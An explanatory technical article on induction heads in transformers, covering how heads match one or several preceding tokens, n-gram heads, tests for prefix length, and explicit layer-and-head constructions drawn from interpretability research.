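# Induction heads that match several preceding tokens: longer-prefix matching and n-gram heads

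## How an induction head works when it matches one token

An induction head is a component that continues repeated patterns in a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. If token B immediately followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability that the model assigns to B as the next token. This works for almost any A and B, so a model can use it to repeat names, phrases or code that never occurred in its training data.

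The simplest induction heads compare only the current token with the earlier text. Others compare the last two, three or more tokens, which helps when the same token has been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. Longer matching builds on the same parts as one-token matching, where they are easiest to see.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic discovered and named these heads in two-layer, attention-only toy models. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which gave the definition that most later work starts from. They looked for the heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

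### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token at every position. It first replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called the token's embedding, and each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at a position is called the residual stream. A final matrix turns this total into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities.

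Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what one layer writes stays available to every later layer unless another layer cancels it. The stream also has room for several items at once. Elhage and colleagues point out that it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works in only 64 or 128. A position can therefore hold its own token in one subspace and, in another, the identity of the token before it, which induction depends on.

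Most transformers alternate two kinds of layer. MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) process each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. One head performs two operations. The first determines where it attends. For the current position $i$ and any position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head computes a score and turns the scores into weights:

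$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $W_Q x_i$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ is the key. (Real models also divide the scores by a constant.) The weights sum to one, and a head "attends" to a position when that position gets a large share. The second operation determines what the head copies:

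$$\text{output}_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j$$

The vectors $W_V x_j$ are called the values. Elhage and colleagues call the computation of attention weights the QK circuit and the copying of information the OV circuit. Much of their analysis relies on the two circuits using separate matrices. Researchers can record all the attention weights in one run of the model, then hold them fixed in a second run to study the copying by itself.

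### The circuit on [A][B] … [A]

Suppose A is followed by B early in the context, and A is now the current token. The model should attend from the second A back to B and copy it. A head in the first layer cannot do this because its score depends only on the two tokens it compares and their positions, and the embedding of B contains no information about A. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are needed because B and the second A share no information at the start.

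A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one just before it and copies the token there into a separate subspace of the residual stream. When B follows A, the residual stream at B then contains both the token B and a record that A came before it.

The induction head sits in a later layer. At the second A, its query encodes "A". Its key at each earlier position encodes the preceding token recorded there, so query and key match at exactly the positions right after an earlier A, which here means at B. The head attends to B, its OV circuit copies B, and the logit of B goes up. A more recent analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes the same mechanism by breaking attention scores down into pairs of interpretable features. In that analysis, the leading pair in a copying induction head would be "current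 token is X" in the query and "token after X" in the key.

The mathematics is short enough to write out. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, built the circuit by hand from three matrices, each of which stores pairs of vectors as a sum of outer products:

$$W^{(1)} = \sum_t p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad W^{(2)} = \sum_k e_k\, (M e_k)^\top, \qquad W_O^{(2)} = \sum_k u_k\, (V e_k)^\top$$

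$W^{(1)}$ gives the attention scores of the first head. It pairs the vector for position $t$ with the vector for position $t-1$, which makes the head a previous-token head. This head copies tokens through the matrix $M$, so a token with embedding $e_k$ arrives one position later as $M e_k$. $W^{(2)}$ gives the attention scores of the induction head and pairs each token's embedding with its copied version. $W_O^{(2)}$ turns what the induction head retrieves through its value matrix $V$ into the output vector $u_k$ for the same token.

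Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of two different embeddings is close to zero and the dot product of an embedding with itself is close to one. The stream at B is $e_B + p + M e_A$, and the query at the second A contains $e_A$. When the two are multiplied through $W^{(2)}$, every term in the sum is close to zero except the one for A, so the score is about 1. At positions that don't follow an A, the score is about 0.

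After the softmax, a score of 1 against 0 gives only a weak preference. In a context of 256 tokens with one match, the matching position would get about 1% of the attention. Multiplying the matrix by 10 would raise that to about 99%. Trained models therefore need large weights in this matrix as well as the right pairs, and Bietti and colleagues note that rescaling the matrices sharpens the pattern.

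When the current token has not occurred before, no key matches. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues examined then attend to the first token, a special marker at the start of every text, and copy almost nothing from it.

### Why only the key needs the earlier head

The query in this circuit needs no preparation, since it encodes the current token and the current token is in the stream from the beginning. All the extra work is on the key side. Olsson and colleagues add that the attended token itself hardly matters for the attention score: the head attends to B because of what came before B. The identity of B matters only for what the head copies. (Heads that match several tokens also need earlier ones in the query, so the circuit has to gather tokens on both sides.)

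Olsson and colleagues tested the key-side account by changing the architecture. They gave each head one trainable number, $\alpha$, that mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $\alpha$ into the range from 0 to 1. With this "smeared key" a head can compare the current token with a position's predecessor without help from any other head. If the previous-token head does nothing essential beyond shifting the key, one layer should now be enough. It was. Ordinary one-layer models never show the sharp early improvement in using context that deeper models show, and one-layer models with smeared keys did show it. Two-layer models showed it earlier in training than before. The result is good evidence about the minimum that induction requires. As its authors say themselves,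 it does not establish that large models do nothing more elaborate.

There is at least one other way to build the circuit, which works through the query. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This only works in models that add position vectors to the residual stream, and many do not.

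The evidence for the standard circuit is strongest in small models. Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which certain "trigger" tokens always had the same successor within one sequence but a different one in the next. Two-layer models predicted the successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. One-layer models got about 55%. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) also cites a proof that a single-layer transformer cannot compute the induction rule on sequences of length N unless its size grows at least in proportion to N. On a synthetic copying task, *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) found previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, and both appeared at the training step where the loss fell.

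Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research ran a more direct check, which Olsson and colleagues published alongside their paper. He replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution survived. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous position recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attention only to exact one-token matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. The textbook description is therefore only approximate for the induction head, and matches on two tokens accounted for part of the remaining difference.

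The circuit is harder to isolate in larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effect of removing previous-token heads on synthetic induction in two open models with about a billion parameters each. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1.00% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing matched random heads caused no drop in either model. A drop is expected if these models use the circuit, but the starting accuracies are too low to show much about how far ordinary copying in these models depends on the same heads.

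### A definition that leaves the length open

Olsson and colleagues wanted a definition that they could apply to models too large to reverse-engineer, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. They fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and tested for two properties, copying and prefix matching. A head copies if its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. It matches prefixes if it attends to earlier tokens that "were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". The prefix is the run of tokens just before the token to be predicted, including the current token.

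Read literally, this wording has the order backwards, because in [A][B] … [A] the attended token B comes after the earlier A. Olsson and colleagues introduced the phrase in a September 2022 correction, and they clarify in the next sentence that the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next.

The words "and/or recent" matter more, since they allow a match of any length. In a footnote, the team says that the simplest heads match one preceding token, and that it often saw heads which "perform a fuzzy match over several preceding tokens". The standard measurement does little to distinguish these two kinds of head. It repeats a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and gives a head a high score if it attends to the token that followed the current token in earlier copies. A token seldom occurs twice in such a short random sequence, so the current token alone nearly always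 identifies the right place, and a head that compares one token can score as well as a head that compares five.

### Statistics in the weights and statistics in the context

A transformer can also predict the next token from short stretches of text without an induction head, and the two abilities are easy to confuse. A classical n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. A bigram model therefore uses only the previous token, and consists of a table giving the probability of each possible next token. A transformer can store such a table in its weights during training. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an output matrix, can only make bigram predictions, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

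Trained models contain tables of this kind. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for the smallest set of parameters that would reproduce bigram predictions when all other parameters, except embeddings and normalisation, were set to zero. About 10 million parameters were enough regardless of model size. Most of them were in MLP layers, especially the first. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters produced predictions that correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model. Removing these subnetworks badly damaged the full models.

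An induction head draws on a different source, the text in front of the model. If A has occurred three times in the context, twice before B and once before C, the three matching keys get equal scores and the head attends one third to each. Its output is then two parts B to one part C. In general, attention spread evenly over the matches yields

$$\hat{P}(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ came right after } a \text{ in this context}}{\text{number of earlier occurrences of } a \text{ in this context}}$$

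which is a bigram model estimated afresh from each text. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) calls a head that does this a statistical induction head, and traces one in a small transformer whose outputs follow the observed transition frequencies. Repeated random tokens tell the two sources apart. No table from training can predict a random sequence, yet the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues tested attended correctly on sequences of random tokens repeated three times.

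The separation is not complete. When Bietti and colleagues used the same trigger tokens in every training sequence, the induction head responded only to those tokens. The hand-built $W^{(2)}$ shows how this can happen, because it is a sum over tokens and a token missing from the sum has no match. In that case, the weights store the list of tokens worth matching, while the successor still comes from the context.

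The two sources also compete, because both add to the same logits. In Bietti and colleagues' experiments, the models learned the fixed bigrams first and the induction head later. Once a model had both, it often predicted the token that the induction head retrieved, but if that token was already among the top bigram predictions, it tended to follow the bigrams instead. Relying on the context can also make some predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after its induction heads formed. The model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" were followed by "Dursley".

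## What counts as matching a longer prefix

Suppose a model has to predict the next token after A B C D B A A B. The current token, B, has occurred twice before, followed by C the first time and A the second, so an induction head that compares only the current token attends equally to that C and that A. The current B comes right after an A, and only the first of the two earlier Bs does too. A head that compares the last two tokens therefore attends only to the C.

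"Matching a longer prefix" can refer to several rules. They all favour C on this text, but they give different results on others, especially when no earlier stretch of text fully matches the current one.

### Exact matches of a fixed length

Number the tokens from left to right, so that $x_1$ is the first A and $x_8$ is the current B. A head at position $i$ treats each position $j$ as a possible place to copy from. Position $j$ is an exact $n$-token match if the $n$ tokens before it are the same, in the same order, as the latest $n$ tokens at $i$:

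$$x_{i-r+1} = x_{j-r} \quad \text{for } r = 1, \dots, n$$

With $r = 1$, this compares the current token with the token just before $j$. With $r = 2$, it compares the tokens one step further back, and so on. The basic induction head uses $n = 1$.

In the running example, position 3 holds C and is a two-token match, because $x_8 = x_2 = $ B and $x_7 = x_1 = $ A. Position 6 holds A and matches only one token, because $x_7$ is A and $x_4$ is D. No position matches three tokens, because nothing comes before the first A.

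Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, turned this rule into an attention formula. They had trained transformers on strings from randomly generated formal languages (artificial languages defined by a set of rules) and found a head that attended to the tokens after earlier copies of the last two. They called heads of this kind n-gram heads and described the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ as

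$$A(n)_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\left[\left(\bigwedge_{k=1}^{n} x_{i-k} = x_{j-k-1}\right) \wedge (i > j)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if all $n$ equalities hold and $j$ comes before $i$, and 0 otherwise. Every matching position gets the same value, so the head divides its attention evenly among the matches.

The printed indices contain a mistake. The first comparison, at $k = 1$, is between $x_{i-1}$ and $x_{j-2}$, so the formula never uses the current token $x_i$. Under this formula, a head of order 2 at the end of the running example would need an earlier A A, which does not occur. The formula also conflicts with the paper's description of the trained head, which attends to C on inputs of the form ABC…AB. To select that C by a two-token match, the head has to compare the current B with the earlier one.

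The Python code in the paper's appendix settles the question. It first compares the current token with every earlier token, then adds the comparisons further back, and finally shifts the result one place to the right so that the head attends to the token after the match. The index should therefore run from 0 to $n-1$:

$$A(n)_{ij} \propto \mathbf{1}\left[\left(\bigwedge_{k=0}^{n-1} x_{i-k} = x_{j-k-1}\right) \wedge (i > j)\right]$$

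This is the exact match defined above, with $k = r - 1$. Akyürek and colleagues used the code in their experiments, so the slip doesn't affect their results.

The numbering of the heads can also be confusing. According to a comment in the code, order 1 means a bigram and order 2 a trigram, because the head matches $n$ tokens and then copies one more. When the same paper compares transformers with classical n-gram models, $n$ includes the predicted token, so a head of order 2 corresponds to a 3-gram model.

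A smaller difference is whether a head can attend to its own position, which matters when a token repeats immediately. The n-gram head can't, because it requires $i > j$. At position 7 of the running example, the current token and the one before it are both A, so position 7 is itself a place where A came after A. The n-gram head ignores this case and finds only the B at position 2. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, let $j$ equal $i$ and so count both. They study transformers trained on Markov chains, random sequences where the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens.

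### Longest, graded and gapped matches

A fixed match length has to be chosen in advance, and the wrong choice can leave a head with nothing to copy. In the running example, a head that requires three matching tokens finds none, even though there is a good two-token match.

One remedy is to use the longest match available. The predictor starts with a long prefix and drops the oldest tokens one at a time until the remaining prefix has occurred before. In classical language models this is called back-off. D'Angelo and colleagues describe one version, Katz back-off, as using the estimate from the longest context with any support, and a shorter context only when the longer one has none. Each prediction therefore uses a single length. In the running example that length is two, so the A at position 6 has no influence.

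A graded rule gives every position a score that rises with each matching token. Here C scores 2 and the A at position 6 scores 1, so this A keeps some influence. The more sharply the softmax separates the two scores, the less influence A has.

Grading leaves open whether the agreeing tokens must be consecutive. D'Angelo and colleagues handle this with a "match mask", the set of compared places at which two contexts agree:

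$$M_j = \{\, r \in \{1, \dots, k\} : x_{i-r+1} = x_{j-r} \,\}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens compared. An exact match has the full set. A shorter match without gaps is an unbroken run from the current token backwards, such as $\{1\}$ or $\{1, 2\}$. A set like $\{2\}$ or $\{1, 3\}$ has a gap. If the score is simply the size of the set, gaps cost no more than any other disagreement.

The running example contains one gapped match if a head may attend to its own position. Position 8 holds B and follows A A. This context matches the current prefix A B on the older token but not on the latest one, so its mask is $\{2\}$ and it counts slightly in favour of another B.

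A second text shows the difference between the rules more clearly: A B C D F E C G A E C. The last three tokens are A E C. Earlier, D came after A B C, which differs only in the middle token, and G came after F E C, which differs only in the oldest token. The table shows what each rule would copy. In the graded rows, the rules compare two tokens in the first text and three in the second, and the numbers are scores.

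| Rule | A B C D B A A B | A B C D F E C G A E C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one token | C and A equally | D and G equally |
| Exact, two tokens | C | G |
| Exact, three tokens | no match | no match |
| Longest available | C | G |
| Graded, no gaps | C 2, A 1 | G 2, D 1 |
| Graded, gaps allowed | C 2, A 1, B 1 | D 2, G 2 |

The one-token rule scores D and G equally because it uses nothing before the current C, and the last rule does too because it counts the matching A despite the gap. Back-off drops the oldest tokens of a context first, so when the middle token doesn't match, the matching A before it doesn't help. Attention can use that A more easily. If an attention score is a sum of separate comparisons, a mismatch removes one term and leaves the others. A head can also weight some positions more than others, which would break the tie between D and G.

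All of these rules require identical tokens at the places that agree. Researchers also use "fuzzy" for heads that match tokens that are only similar. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists prefixes of several tokens among the "fuzzier" forms of induction, along with matches between translations or related meanings. One of its examples is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", apparently because the words share a vowel sound. That head accepts similar tokens as a match, which is separate from how many tokens it compares.

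### Why longer is not always better

Every match of three tokens is also a match of two and of one, so lengthening the prefix can only remove candidates. The running example has two candidates at length one, one at length two and none at length three. The two-token prediction is more specific than the one-token prediction, but it gives C all the probability based on a single occurrence.

D'Angelo and colleagues point out that exact matches of many tokens are too rare for reliable prediction, and that plain counting assigns zero probability to any successor that has not yet appeared. One of their settings has a vocabulary of five tokens and sequences of 64 tokens. Each of the five possible one-token contexts occurs about 13 times on average. Each of the 25 two-token contexts occurs about 2.5 times on average, which is very little data for estimating the probabilities of five successors. There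 would be 125 three-token contexts, about twice the number of positions in the sequence.

If the next token depends on the last two, a one-token match pools cases with different successors. Its estimate approaches the average of those cases, and more text does not correct this. The best match length therefore depends on both how the data were generated and how much text the model has already read.

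When no match exists, all the attention weights in Akyürek and colleagues' code are zero, so the head retrieves nothing. A standard head's weights can't all be zero, because softmax makes them sum to one, but the head can attend to the marker at the start of the text instead.

### Testing how many tokens a head compares

The usual test for induction heads, which scores their attention on repeated random tokens, provides little evidence of how long a prefix they match. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran a typical version in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They drew 50 random tokens, excluding the 4% most common and 4% least common vocabulary tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and averaged each head's score over five such sequences. About 3% of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads scored 0.3 or more, with scores as high as 0.98.

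Heads that compare one token and heads that compare five can score about equally here, because almost every position has a long match. The match grows by one token at each step of the second copy, so only four of the 150 positions in the last three copies have a match of fewer than five tokens.

If a token happens to repeat within the 50 tokens, a one-token head would divide its attention between the matches, which could reveal a small difference from a head that matches a longer prefix. Some versions of the test exclude such repeats. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses 50 unique tokens to score the heads of SpiritLM, a model that processes both speech and text.

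Crosbie and Shutova say that the score is a proxy and that identifying a true induction head requires examining its mechanism. The score works well enough for their purpose of finding heads that continue repeated patterns and measuring what the model loses without them. But when they removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores, they may have removed one-token and long-prefix heads together, so their results cannot show which prefix length mattered.

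Scores from ordinary text are also hard to interpret. Luger and colleagues average a head's attention over the places in a standard dataset where a token recurs and literal induction would apply. Natural repeats vary in length, so a low score might come from a head that requires three matching tokens and doesn't respond at most of these places, or from a head that has little to do with induction.

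A better test controls how much of the prefix matches. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses 128-token sequences that repeat one chosen token, A, among otherwise random ones. The tokens before the two As will usually differ, so the match is normally one token long. The paper describes its score as attention from the second A to the first, but a test for induction would measure attention from the second A to the token after the first. A head that did well on 50 repeated tokens but poorly on this modified test would probably need more than one matching token.

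Researchers can extend the same idea to any length. Consider these three texts, where the dots stand for unrelated tokens:

- E B C … F B
- E A B C … F A B
- E D A B C … F D A B

The matching prefixes are one, two and three tokens long, and the different letters E and F stop the match from extending further. The test measures attention from the final B to C. A one-token head should show about the same attention in all three texts, while a head that requires two tokens should show low attention in the first and high attention in the other two. The distance between the final B and C should be the same in all three texts, because some heads are sensitive to distance.

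A head may use the earlier tokens and still give a flat result. Each text has only one good candidate, so a head with a graded rule may give it most of the attention even when only one token matches. The running example is a stricter test because it has two candidates. A one-token head should divide its attention about equally between C and the A at position 6, while a head that also uses the previous token should prefer C.

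The other approach is to start with a real match and corrupt only its earlier tokens. Changing the first token of the running example gives E B C D B A A B. The current B still matches the B before C, so a one-token head should attend to C as before. A head that must match two tokens has lost its only match, so its attention to C should fall. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used both, varying the prefix length in random repeats and corrupting the earlier token of real matches. They wanted to know why GPT-2 Small has several induction heads that seem to do the same job, and suspected that some respond mainly to long prefixes.

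Corruption works on ordinary text and leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. But replacing a token can also change the meaning of the passage, so a drop in attention may come from that change and not from the broken match. Researchers can check for this by replacing a nearby token outside the prefix and comparing the results. They can also corrupt one position at a time, first two tokens back, then three, then four, to find out how far back a head compares tokens. If corrupting the third token back still changes the head's attention when the second is already corrupted, the head accepts matches with gaps.

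## How a transformer gathers several preceding tokens

A head that matches two tokens depends on earlier heads for both its query and its key, whereas the basic induction head depends on them only for its key. The match requires both $x_i = x_{j-1}$ and $x_{i-1} = x_{j-2}$. Earlier heads therefore have to copy $x_{i-1}$ to position $i$, so that the query contains it along with $x_i$, and copy $x_{j-1}$ and $x_{j-2}$ to position $j$ for the key.

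For a match of $k$ tokens, the query needs the tokens at lags 0 to $k-1$ and the key needs those at lags 1 to $k$. Most of the copying serves both, because each head runs at every position. For example, the same previous-token head supplies $x_{i-1}$ to the query at $i$ and $x_{j-1}$ to the key at $j$. Each position ends up with $k+1$ tokens, its own and the $k$ before it. The matching head copies the position's own token if it attends there. A transformer can collect the preceding tokens in several ways, with tradeoffs between the number of heads, the number of layers and the numerical precision required.

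### One head for each lag

The most direct design gives every lag its own head. D'Angelo and colleagues used it to prove that two layers are enough for any $k$, with $k$ heads in the first layer and one in the second. They chose every weight by hand in a "disentangled" transformer, which has no MLP layers and appends each head's output to the residual stream as a new block instead of adding it. Each token enters as a one-hot vector.

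The first-layer heads ignore the identity of the tokens. Head $h$ gives a large constant score to the position $h$ places back and zero to all others, so nearly all its attention goes there. After this layer, the stream at position $i$ consists of $k+1$ blocks:

$$(x_i,\ x_{i-1},\ \dots,\ x_{i-k})$$

The second-layer head has to compare each of the query's tokens with a key token one step further back. Its weight matrix therefore pairs block $r-1$ of the query with block $r$ of the key. For $k = 2$, with the query's blocks as rows and the key's blocks as columns, the matrix is

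$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \beta_2 I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each comparison counts. The dot product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if they stand for the same token and 0 otherwise, so the score is

$$s_{ij} = \beta_1\, \mathbf{1}[x_i = x_{j-1}] + \beta_2\, \mathbf{1}[x_{i-1} = x_{j-2}]$$

In the running example, A B C D B A A B, the query at position 8 contributes B and A. The candidate positions hold these tokens and get these scores:

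| Position $j$ | $x_j$ | $x_{j-1}$ | $x_{j-2}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | B | A | $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ |
| 4 | D | C | B | 0 |
| 5 | B | D | C | 0 |
| 6 | A | B | D | $\beta_1$ |
| 7 | A | A | B | 0 |
| 8 | B | A | A | $\beta_2$ |

Position 3 gets the highest attention score, so the head copies C. (A separate positional term keeps the head from attending to positions 1 and 2, which have fewer than two tokens before them.) Without the shift in the matrix, the head would attend to earlier positions where the current token is B and the previous token is A. The only such position is 2, so the head would copy B instead of C.

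Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) had already proved a closely related result in *Transformers on Markov Data*. It concerns the "conditional $k$-gram model", which gives each possible next token a probability equal to the frequency with which it followed earlier copies of the last $k$ tokens in the same sequence. (In classical numbering this is a $(k+1)$-gram model.) Theorem 4.4 states that an attention-only transformer with two layers and $k$ heads can represent this model with a residual stream of width $(k+2)S + k + 1$, where $S$ is the vocabulary size. This width is made up of $k+1$ blocks of size $S$ for the tokens, one more block for the output, and $k+1$ numbers for handling positions. A real model would need far fewer dimensions because it can store tokens as nearly orthogonal vectors.

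Training can produce this design. D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer models on Markov chains with $k = 2$ and five tokens. In both the disentangled model and a standard transformer of width 64 with MLP layers, one first-layer head learned to copy from lag 1 and the other from lag 2. The disentangled model also learned the shifted blocks in its second-layer matrix. But the models had one first-layer head for each lag, so the experiment does not show what they would learn with fewer heads than lags.

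### Passing tokens along through several layers

With one head per layer, a later head can copy what an earlier head has already copied. Suppose every layer has a previous-token head. After the first layer, position $i-1$ holds both $x_{i-1}$ and $x_{i-2}$, so the second-layer head at position $i$ can copy $x_{i-2}$ from position $i-1$ without attending two positions back. Each further layer adds one token. Akyürek and colleagues saw two previous-token heads stacked this way below the matching head in one of their trained models.

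Longer lags are faster. In the construction by Rajaraman and colleagues, the first layer copies from lag 1, the second from lag 2, the third from lag 4, and so on. By the time the second layer copies from two places back, that position already holds two tokens, so the total doubles. The table shows what position 8 of the running example holds after each layer, latest token first:

| Copying layers | Lag 1 in every layer | Lags 1, 2, 4 |
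|---|---|---|
| 0 | B | B |
| 1 | B A | B A |
| 2 | B A A | B A A B |
| 3 | B A A B | B A A B D C B A |

If the lag doubles at each layer, a position holds $2^m$ tokens after $m$ layers. It needs $k+1$ tokens, so $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$ copying layers are enough, and one more layer does the matching. For $k = 7$, the total is four layers, compared with eight when using only previous-token heads.

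Theorem 4.5 in the paper gives the total number of layers as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$, which seems to leave out the matching layer. For $k = 1$ the formula gives one layer, but the paper's construction for one-token matching has two. For $k = 6$ the formula gives three, but a lower bound in the same paper rules out three layers for models of this type. The correct total is probably $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$.

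The doubling design uses fewer heads but doesn't reduce the width, since every position still has to store all the tokens separately. Each copying head splits its attention equally between its own position and the one it copies from, then writes the sum of their contents into an unused block. The position's old contents stay in their own block, and subtracting them from the sum recovers the copied tokens in order. The matching head's query and key matrices can include this subtraction. The width is at most $2k(S+1) + S$, up to about twice that of the design with one head for each lag.

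### What happens if the copies lose their order

The separate blocks matter because heads in an ordinary transformer add their outputs to one shared stream. If a second previous-token head writes the token from lag 2 into the subspace that already holds the token from lag 1, the stream contains only their sum.

Suppose a head in the running example compared such sums. Writing $e_A$ for the one-hot vector of A, the query would be $e_B + e_A$ and each key would be the sum of the two tokens before that position. Position 3 comes after A B and correctly scores 2. Position 7 comes after B A and also scores 2, because the sum is the same in either order. Position 8 comes after A A and scores 2 as well, because the A in the query matches twice. The head would divide most of its attention equally among C, A and B. A one-token head, which divides its attention between C and A, would do better.

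### Encoding order in unequal weights

One head can nevertheless collect several tokens in a single block and preserve their order, if it attends to each of them with a different weight. The proofs by Rajaraman and colleagues use weights that double or triple with each step back. With tripling, the sums for the query and the key are

$$u_i = \sum_{r=0}^{k-1} 3^r e_{x_{i-r}}, \qquad v_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} 3^{r-1} e_{x_{j-r}}$$

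A softmax head can produce these sums, up to a constant factor, if its attention score rises by $\log 3$ with each step back and is very low beyond the last position it needs. Different sets of powers of three never have the same total, so the entry for a token shows every position where it occurred. If $k = 2$ and the entry for A is 4, then A occurred at both positions, because $4 = 1 + 3$.

Two sums are equal exactly when all $k$ tokens agree in order, but a plain dot product doesn't test for equality. At position 8 of the running example, the query is $u_8 = e_B + 3e_A$, and the comparisons come out as follows:

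| Position $j$ | Two tokens before it | $v_j$ | Dot product with $u_8$ | After scaling both to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A B | $e_B + 3e_A$ | 10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | B C | $e_C + 3e_B$ | 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | C D | $e_D + 3e_C$ | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | D B | $e_B + 3e_D$ | 1 | 0.10 |
| 7 | B A | $e_A + 3e_B$ | 6 | 0.60 |
| 8 | A A | $4e_A$ | 12 | 0.95 |

With the plain dot product, position 8 scores higher than the true match at position 3 because $4e_A$ is a longer vector. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes this, since the dot product of two unit vectors reaches 1 only if they are identical.

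Layer normalisation, a standard transformer component, can do the scaling. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Rajaraman and colleagues store a negated copy of the vector next to the original, which makes the mean zero. Dividing by the standard deviation is then the same as dividing by the vector's length, up to a constant factor.

The drawback is that the true match scores only slightly higher than a near match. Position 8 scores 0.95 and the true match, position 3, scores 1, so the head would have to multiply its scores by about 90 to prefer position 3 by 99 to 1. The gap is much smaller for longer prefixes. If $k = 8$ and an earlier context differs from the current one only in the latest token, its normalised score falls short of 1 by about one part in 5.4 million, assuming all the tokens involved are different from one another. That difference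 is far too small for 16-bit arithmetic and close to the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. With separate blocks, a mismatch in one token always removes that token's full $\beta$ from the score, however large $k$ is.

The encoding can also score a match on the older token above a match on the latest one. Position 6 matches the query only on the latest token and scores 0.10, while position 8 matches only on the older token and scores 0.95. These scores would be of little use for falling back on the latest token when no full match exists.

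### Constant-depth constructions

With unequal weights, the number of heads and layers no longer grows with $k$. By Theorem 5.1 of Rajaraman and colleagues, a transformer with three layers and one head per layer can represent the conditional $k$-gram model for any $k$. It requires relative position encodings and layer normalisation, and its width is proportional to $S$. The first two layers compute the two weighted sums, one as a query and one as a key, and the third layer compares them.

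Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, reduced this to two layers. In the construction for Theorem 2, two heads in the first layer compute both sums at once, and the second layer has one head. The width is $6S + 3$, which apparently excludes the negated copies for layer normalisation. The construction for Theorem 3 has the same width but only one head in each layer.

The first-layer head in Theorem 3 computes only the key's sum, $v_i$, and the MLP layers work out the query's sum from it. The two sums have most of their tokens in common, so

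$$u_i = e_{x_i} + 3v_i - 3^k e_{x_{i-k}}$$

The current token $x_i$ is still in the residual stream, which leaves only the oldest token, $x_{i-k}$, to find. Its weight in $v_i$ is $3^{k-1}$, more than the combined weight of all later tokens. An MLP can therefore subtract a threshold from every entry and set negative results to zero, leaving only the oldest token's entry. Layer normalisation then rescales this entry to 1.

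In the running example, $v_8 = 4e_A$. The entry for A is above 3, so the oldest token is A, and the formula gives the correct query, $e_B + 12e_A - 9e_A = e_B + 3e_A$.

According to the appendix, the version with one head per layer needs three MLP layers between the two attention layers, or two if the model normalises the queries and keys of the second attention layer. The version with two first-layer heads needs two MLP layers, or none if the model normalises those queries and keys. Leaving out the MLP layers introduces a small error near the start of the text. After scaling, a single A looks the same as A A, so a position with only one token before it can look like a full match. The error shrinks as the text gets longer and true matches accumulate.

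The constructions compare as follows:

| Design | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Requires besides attention | Total heads for $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head for each lag | 2 | $k$, then 1 | $(k+2)S + k + 1$ | nothing | 9 |
| Doubling lags | $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$ | 1 | at most $2k(S+1) + S$ | nothing | 5 |
| Two weighted sums, one after the other | 3 | 1 | proportional to $S$ | layer normalisation, MLPs | 3 |
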